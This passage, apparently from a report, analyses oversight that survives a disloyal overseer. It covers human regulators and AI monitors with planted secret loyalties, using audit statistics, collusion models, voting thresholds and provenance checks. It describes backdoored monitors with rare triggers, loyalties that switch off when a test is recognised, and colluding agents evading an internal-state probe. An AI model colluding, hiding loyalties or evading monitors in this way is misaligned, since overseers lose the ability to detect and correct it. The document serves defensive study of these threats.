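The short list also makes sense only for the most ambitious plots. FirstEnergy, which admitted paying to influence an Ohio regulator, would not have been on a list of the world's 25 most dangerous principals. A monitor that reviews a bank's payments could be loyal to any of the bank's customers. But the bank has a complete list of its customers, and testing a payment decision is much quicker than testing a long conversation.

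### What can auditors do with a model that they can't do with a person?

Auditors can copy a model and test the copy while the original keeps working. Each new copy starts with no memory of earlier tests, whereas Ames could draw on his first polygraph test when he took his second. Auditors can also replay a case with only the names changed instead of searching for matching cases.

Investigators can then repeat the test on a scale no person could match. Suppose a monitor normally clears 60% of cases but clears 70% for its hidden principal. Checking 25 names at the usual 5% significance level would probably produce a false lead or two, so investigators might use 0.2% instead. That would take about 700 cases per name, or 17,500 decisions in total. A model could make them quickly, and investigators could repeat the test after every update.

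Rare triggers limit this advantage. If a loyalty affects a fraction r of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If a loyalty affects one case in 100,000, an audit of 10,000 trials has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 trials. These figures assume that the test cases resemble the real ones. If the trigger is a secret code, or a type of customer the auditor never thinks to imitate, more trials of the same kind will not help.

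A loyalty might also switch off when the model recognises a test. In one set of instructions for Petri, Lamerton and Roger's conditions for their planted loyalty included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. An obvious test would not meet that condition. That could be another reason their audits found so little, although they did not measure its effect separately.

Probes do not fully solve the problem either. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and told the colluders to evade it, the probe caught 55% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents were only told to evade the probe, and a model trained to evade it might do better.

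The most natural test would mix real cases from the monitor's past work, with the names changed, into its current work. The monitor would then have little reason to treat the old cases differently. The auditor would have to change every other detail that pointed to the original party, such as an address or a well-known product, because a mismatch could reveal the test. Past cases also cannot contain a trigger that the attacker has not yet used.

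## How can oversight be arranged so that one disloyal overseer cannot defeat it?

Screening and audits will miss some disloyal overseers, so an official principal should plan as if one may be present. It can try to ensure that overseers gain nothing from disloyalty. It can also add overseers whom the disloyal one does not control. This helps whatever the disloyal overseer's motive, but only if the added overseers do not share the same weakness.

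### Outbidding a bribe

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled oversight as a relationship between a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent has a secret that matters to the principal, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of it. The supervisor can show the proof or claim to have found nothing, but cannot forge proof. Because exposure would hurt the agent, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to stay silent.

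Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the model to a regulator who reports to Congress on a monopoly, and worked out how large a reward for reporting must be. Let L be the agent's loss from exposure, and let k be the amount the agent must spend to give the supervisor one dollar's worth of benefit. The agent can then offer a benefit of at most L ÷ k, so collusion stops paying when

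reward ≥ L ÷ k.

If exposure would cost the agent 100 and half of any bribe is wasted, the overseer would receive at most 50, so a reward of at least 50 removes the gain from collusion.

A bribe is worth less to an official than it costs the briber, because it carries legal risk, because the official would rather have cash than an expensive dinner, and because favouring an industry may conflict with the official's sense of public service. Making bribery more awkward widens this gap, so a smaller reward is enough to keep the official honest. If three-quarters of a bribe of 100 went to waste, a reward of 25 would be enough. Disclosure rules and checks of bank records therefore have some value even when they catch nobody.

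The principal can also lower the agent's stake in collusion. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress does this by letting an efficient firm keep less of the profit it makes by hiding its efficiency. The drawback is that an inefficient firm has less reason to cut its costs. Laffont and Tirole suspect that bribes are the small, visible part of the problem, and that most of the loss comes from rules like this one, which exist only to prevent collusion.

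Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied shareholders who use auditors to check a manager. They found that punishing the manager more heavily raises the bribe the manager may offer. They compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but do not. Under the best contract, it may be that shareholders call in the external auditor at random.

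Suppose, using invented numbers, that an internal auditor can hide something that would cost the manager 100, and that half of any bribe is wasted. An external auditor re-examines a share q of the cases that the internal auditor clears, and an internal auditor who is caught hiding something loses 150. Because the bribe now buys only a 1 − q chance of escape, it is worth at most 50(1 − q) to the internal auditor, whose expected loss is 150q. These are equal when q is 0.25, so re-examining a quarter of the cleared cases would make a reward unnecessary. If the manager's penalty doubled to 200, the bribe could be worth up to 100(1 − q), and the external auditor would have to re-examine 40% of the cases.

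Rewards are also expensive because honest auditors collect them too, as Kofman and Lawarree (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*. Suppose 20 auditors each find a violation and one of them would take a bribe to hide it. Without rewards, the other 19 still report. Paying 50 for every report would cost 1,000 and produce one more report. Unless that one violation is very harmful, the principal might do better to tolerate some collusion, although dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent for everybody.

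The agent might also pay the supervisor to stop looking, so that there is never any proof to hide. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the principal can ignore it if looking is cheap and likely to find proof, presumably because the supervisor then does better by looking and claiming the reward.

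Tirole's assumption that nobody can forge proof matters a lot in practice. If supervisors can invent evidence, rewarding them for reports also encourages them to accuse innocent people, or to threaten them with accusations unless they pay.

### Overseers whom money does not move

A reward of 50 will not sway an overseer who would protect the hidden principal without being paid. Ana Montes and Nathan Laatsch, for example, acted out of political conviction. With no bribe to outbid, the official principal would have to pay such an overseer more than the cause is worth to them. An external audit also deters them less, since someone willing to risk prison may not mind losing a bonus.

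Payment has no effect on an AI monitor unless a developer converts it into a training signal. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the nearest equivalents of fines and bans: penalties during training, loss of access to tools, and exclusion from a system. In one simulation it describes, pricing algorithms stopped colluding as the penalty grew. That penalty applied whenever a price rose above the market average, which is easy to detect, but a developer cannot penalise a secret loyalty that has never shown in a monitor's behaviour.

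A ban on a model can also fail because a developer can change the model slightly and release it under a new name. If the loyalty is in the part that stays the same, the new model will have it too. Penalties make more sense for the people and companies behind a model, who have money and careers to lose.

A second reviewer can find what a spy or a tampered model left out, because the evidence exists regardless of the first overseer's motive. Adding reviewers is therefore more useful against such loyalties than paying overseers more.

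### Reaching agreement when someone is lying

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how many members a group needs to reach agreement if some of them may lie. They were designing computer systems whose faulty parts might send conflicting information to other parts, and they described the parts as generals around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. If the messages are unsigned, agreement despite m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals, so one traitor requires four generals and two require seven.

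Three members are too few to guarantee that the loyal ones agree, even when only one is disloyal. Suppose a lead investigator tells two colleagues, Ann and Ben, what to do about a case. The lead tells Ann to prosecute, but Ben tells her that the lead told him to close the case. Either Ben is lying or the lead gave them different instructions. Ann cannot tell which, so she has to follow the instruction she heard, in case the lead is loyal. If Ben was told to close the case, he has to follow his instruction for the same reason. A disloyal lead can therefore make two loyal colleagues act on opposite instructions.

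Adding a fourth member solves this. Each of the three colleagues repeats the lead's message to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions they have received. If one colleague lies, the other two still receive two true versions and only one false one. If the lead sends conflicting messages, the colleagues still have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

Signatures make the task much easier. If nobody can forge or alter a signed message, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. Most oversight bodies can get much of this benefit by putting instructions and findings in signed documents that every member receives, instead of relying on private conversations.

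But members can all agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method only ensures that everyone uses the same value, which may be meaningless if its source is faulty. They recommend several separate sources for important information, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. In an oversight body, at least two members should therefore read the original evidence instead of one person's summary. The method also does not stop a traitor from telling the enemy the plan.

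"The Byzantine Generals Problem" argues that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal members are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This is less reassuring for oversight, because honest overseers often split when the evidence is hard to read, and one of the two answers is still wrong. The five-member panel caught 94% of violations when everyone was honest, but many more got through when one member always voted to clear, even though the members all agreed on how each had voted.

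### How many votes should trigger an investigation?

That panel required three of five votes to flag a case. Lowering the threshold makes it harder for a disloyal member to protect a violator by voting to clear, but it also produces more false alarms. The table assumes that each honest member independently detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent cases. As before, a warning cuts honest members' detection rate to 40%.

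| Votes needed | Violations caught if one member always clears | Violations caught if that member also warns the violator | Innocent cases flagged if all five are honest | Innocent cases flagged if one member flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 87% | 23% | 100% |
| Two | 97% | 52% | 2.3% | 19% |
| Three | 82% | 18% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

If any member may escalate a case, a violation escapes only when all four honest members miss it, which happens 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. Under majority vote, a violation escapes if two of the four miss it. The difference is largest after a leak, when letting any member escalate still catches 87% of violations and majority vote catches 18%.

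Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a case is escalated. If the panel has five honest members and reviews 1,000 cases, ten of which are violations, the one-vote rule would flag about 224 innocent cases, the two-vote rule about 22, and majority vote about one. Flagging 224 innocent cases may be tolerable if a flag only leads to a second reading, but not if it suspends someone from work. Requiring two votes looks like the best compromise for these numbers.

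A disloyal member can also abuse the one-vote rule by flagging everything. This could bury the hidden principal's case among hundreds of others, or make colleagues so tired of alarms that they stop reading them. Recording who raised each flag, and how often that member was right, would expose this fairly quickly.

Who handles the case next also matters more than the threshold. In the Leonard Francis case, Navy investigators passed a complaint to an office where, according to court records, Francis was secretly paying two officials. It would be safer to send flagged cases to a randomly chosen reviewer from another office, and to tell the member who raised the flag what happened to the case.

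### When two monitors are really one

All these figures assume that members fail independently, and copies of an AI model do not. Suppose two monitors share a 4% chance that the same tampering affected both, and each has a separate 1% chance of being compromised in some other way. The chance that both are compromised is

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01² = 0.0401, or about 4%.

If two monitors each have roughly a 5% chance of being compromised, but a shared risk means both are compromised about 4% of the time, the second adds very little protection. Someone who assumed independence would multiply 5% by 5% and expect both to be compromised only 0.25% of the time. Adding a third monitor, or a hundredth, would still leave about a 4% chance that all of them are compromised if the new ones shared the same risk.

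A second monitor from a separate source would help more, even if it were worse. If it had a 10% chance of being compromised, for reasons unrelated to the first, both monitors would fail together about 0.5% of the time, an eighth as often as the matched pair.

Developers usually adapt a broadly trained base model for particular jobs, so two monitors with different names and instructions may have the same base. If someone planted a loyalty in that base and later training did not remove it, both monitors would inherit it. Choosing a monitor from another model family reduces this risk. It also helps avoid bias, since models acting as judges often favour answers from their own family.

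To judge whether two monitors are independent, an organisation needs each one's provenance, the record of who built it, from what data and base model, and who could alter it. The useful comparisons are fairly concrete:

- whether the monitors have the same base model
- whether one learned from the other's outputs
- whether they share training data or a supplier of labelled examples
- whether the same person could change both
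- whether they run on systems that the same administrator controls

Test scores are a poor substitute for these records. Two monitors that make different ordinary mistakes may still share a dormant loyalty that would produce no common errors until its trigger appeared. The records can also be unreliable if the person who tampered with a model keeps them, so somebody else should hold a copy that the development team cannot edit.

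Complete independence is probably impossible. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a document planted on the web could reach several of them. Adding reviewers makes a vote harder to corrupt but also increases the risk of a leak, and using more suppliers lets more people see confidential cases. If five members each have an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 23%.

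### Rotation and random assignment

Agencies often rotate staff so that nobody becomes too close to the people they oversee. Idowu and colleagues list this among the standard defences against regulators adopting an industry's outlook. Rotation also means a successor reads the old files and a hidden principal has to recruit again.

Rotating overseers shortens the time a disloyal one can protect a company, but does not necessarily make protection rarer. Suppose one overseer in 20 would protect a certain company. If the company keeps the same overseer for ten years, it has a 5% chance of being protected for all ten. If it gets a new, randomly chosen overseer every year, it has a 40% chance of at least one protected year, but practically no chance of ten. In both cases, the company gets an average of half a protected year over the decade. Rotation is therefore valuable against a fraud that must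 stay hidden for a decade, because the next overseer can uncover it. It helps much less against a hidden principal who needs only one favourable decision that nobody can reverse.

Rotation also replaces experienced overseers with newcomers, who may need years to understand a complicated company. Each new post can give a spy such as Robert Hanssen access to new secrets.

Random assignment stops those being overseen from choosing a friendly overseer. It was one of several changes that together made Gujarat's auditors more honest. The draw should happen late, so that a hidden principal has little time to approach the person selected, and nobody with an interest in the case should run it. Random assignment works best with a large pool of overseers. If only three people understand a technology and one of them is disloyal, a random draw picks that person a third of the time.

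An organisation can also pick an AI monitor at random for each case, so that an agent cannot tailor its behaviour to one known monitor. But if the monitors are all versions of the same base model, random selection offers little protection against a loyalty in that model. Replacing a monitor with its own next version offers little protection for the same reason.

### Dividing access and authority

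Limiting what each overseer can see limits what a disloyal one can leak. If the 47 names that Jeffrey Wada leaked to KPMG had been split evenly among ten employees of the audit regulator, each able to see only their own share, one leaker could have passed on about five.

Dividing work among teams can also hide patterns from honest staff, as when two SEC offices examined Bernard Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other's work. An agency can reduce this problem by having a small, closely monitored group compare cases across teams, though its members will be especially valuable to a hidden principal. The agency also needs someone to read the access logs routinely, which the FBI did not do while Hanssen was spying.

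Decisions can be split among officials, just as files can. One official might choose the cases, another assign reviewers, and a third write the summary. In construction projects, according to Idowu and colleagues, outside observers called probity advisors sit in on bid evaluations solely to watch for side deals. Such an observer would be a useful check on a chair who controls the agenda.

Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, explain why a government might limit an official's powers. Taking away useful powers could only do harm if officials were certain to serve the public, but it makes sense when some may side with an industry. Their example is a rule that lets a regulator set a monopoly's prices but not subsidise it. A regulator who wants to favour the firm must then allow a high price, which customers have a reason to challenge at a hearing or in court.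 The rule also prevents a loyal regulator from using a subsidy where it would be the best policy. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much damage collusion would do and how well outsiders watch.

For an AI monitor, the equivalent is to separate the people who train it from those who test it and those who approve its release. Suppose ten engineers can alter a model, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to tamper with it. If any one of them can make a change alone, the chance that someone is both willing and able to tamper is about 10%. If every change needs two engineers, at least two of the ten must be willing. The chance of that is about 0.4%, and the two would still have to find each other.

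This protection disappears if a manager can order the second engineer to approve a change without reading it. Executives may be the people most able to plant a loyalty, so the rule has to apply to them too. The rule also slows urgent repairs, and an emergency exception would need a later review by someone who did not request the exception.

### Protecting people who report

Colleagues noticed something wrong in several of the human cases, but their reports, such as the one from Hanssen's brother-in-law, often led to no action. A report is more likely to be acted on if it reaches at least two people who do not work for each other. Otherwise it may go only to the disloyal overseer, who then learns what the organisation knows and who reported it.

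Rewards and leniency can give insiders a reason to come forward. Idowu and colleagues write that American experience suggests paying whistleblowers a share of the fines can produce many more good tips. They also describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Offering leniency to the first conspirator who confesses makes every conspirator less sure of the others. This seems promising against secret loyalties in AI models, even if the model itself would not respond to the offer, because planting such a loyalty may take several people.

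Idowu and colleagues also propose AI agents whose job is to report collusion by other agents. Such an agent might detect signals that a person would miss, but it is another monitor, so it needs its own provenance check.

Encouraging people to report suspected disloyalty can lead to false accusations, which can ruin careers, as the CIA's mole hunt did. Rewarding only confirmed findings reduces the temptation to accuse people without evidence. Protection from retaliation should cover honest mistakes, or people will stay silent unless they already have proof.

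Illinois's new AI law bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

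These protections are narrow. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed strange training data might not qualify. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from a monitor that secretly favoured one client's payments would usually fall well below those thresholds.

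### Who evaluates the AI evaluators?

A government that checks AI models for secret loyalties has a conflict of interest, because its own leaders could be the hidden principals. Dillingham and colleagues therefore propose an American technical team outside the executive branch that would report to Congress and have legal authority to test any model the government uses. It could sit in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995.

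Until then, they want independent researchers to test commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as the public. This could help a company, which could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty that evaluators would find it. Current audits can't guarantee that, but even a moderate chance of discovery might discourage the official. Routine testing would also make it more noticeable if a company suddenly shut evaluators out. Tests of public models would still miss any change made only to a government version.

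A congressional team might be slow to look for loyalty to the leaders who set its budget, but it has good reason to look for loyalty to the president. A foreign government's institute has good reason to look for loyalty to American officials of any branch. These different motives support having several evaluators who answer to different people.

Evaluators can also have undisclosed ties to AI companies. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch AI did not disclose this publicly until December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored highly on the test. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI for independent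 checks. It acknowledged that it should have been more open, including with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

There is no public evidence that the funding changed the problems or the scores, so this was a concealed conflict of interest but not, as far as anyone knows, an undisclosed loyalty. People who saw the o3 score could not judge the tie for themselves until it was disclosed. The separate set of problems was a sensible form of divided access because it let Epoch AI test models without relying on OpenAI's promise.

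Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer usually depends on it for access. In the 2025 experiment where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, the one team that failed could only question the model. Dillingham and colleagues note that most outside auditors have the same limited access. The developer decides who gets deeper access, for how long and before which release. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back, much as Gujarat's auditors had reason to worry about losing a client.

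### What Illinois requires of auditors

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, developers of the most heavily trained models must hire an outside auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of advanced models, and the audit report must list the staff involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

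The law also entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which is an improvement on access only at the developer's invitation. The developer may still restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These limits can protect trade secrets and the model itself from theft, but they also make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work later.

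The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who owns no shares in the developer can still want next year's contract. The audit provisions do not limit how long one firm may serve, and they require neither a waiting period before its staff can join the developer nor random re-checks like those in Gujarat.

The state may not see everything the auditor wrote, either. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The developer may have removed the passages that someone would need to find a hidden tie.

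The audit covers compliance with the law and isn't designed to find secret loyalties, but it could help indirectly. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders as well as outsiders, and auditors must assess developers' internal controls. An auditor might discover that one engineer can alter a model without a second approval. The audit is less suited to detecting a loyalty planted on a senior executive's orders, because the company may have authorised the change.

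### The case for using insiders

Stricter rules on independence would exclude some of the people best able to do the work. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first. Traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or have ties to developers. Laffont and Tirole noted a similar problem in 1988 with banning officials from moving to the firms they regulated, since experienced managers were scarce. The study of SEC lawyers also suggests that a person's next job is weak evidence of past leniency.

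On the five-member panel, expertise can outweigh the harm done by one disloyal member. Suppose five outsiders have no ties to the industry but each detect only 60% of violations. By majority vote, they catch 68%. Five insiders who each detect 80% would still catch 82% if one of them were disloyal and always voted to clear, so the insiders are the better choice by this measure.

If the disloyal insider can warn the violator, the result reverses and the panel catches only 18%. Insiders are therefore most useful for judging evidence, and most dangerous when they know what the overseer will look at next. An oversight body can have them judge evidence and leave the schedule, the choice of reviewers and the list of witnesses to people without ties to the industry. The insiders should declare their past and present ties, and at least one outsider should read the same evidence and be able to escalate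 a case without the insiders' consent.
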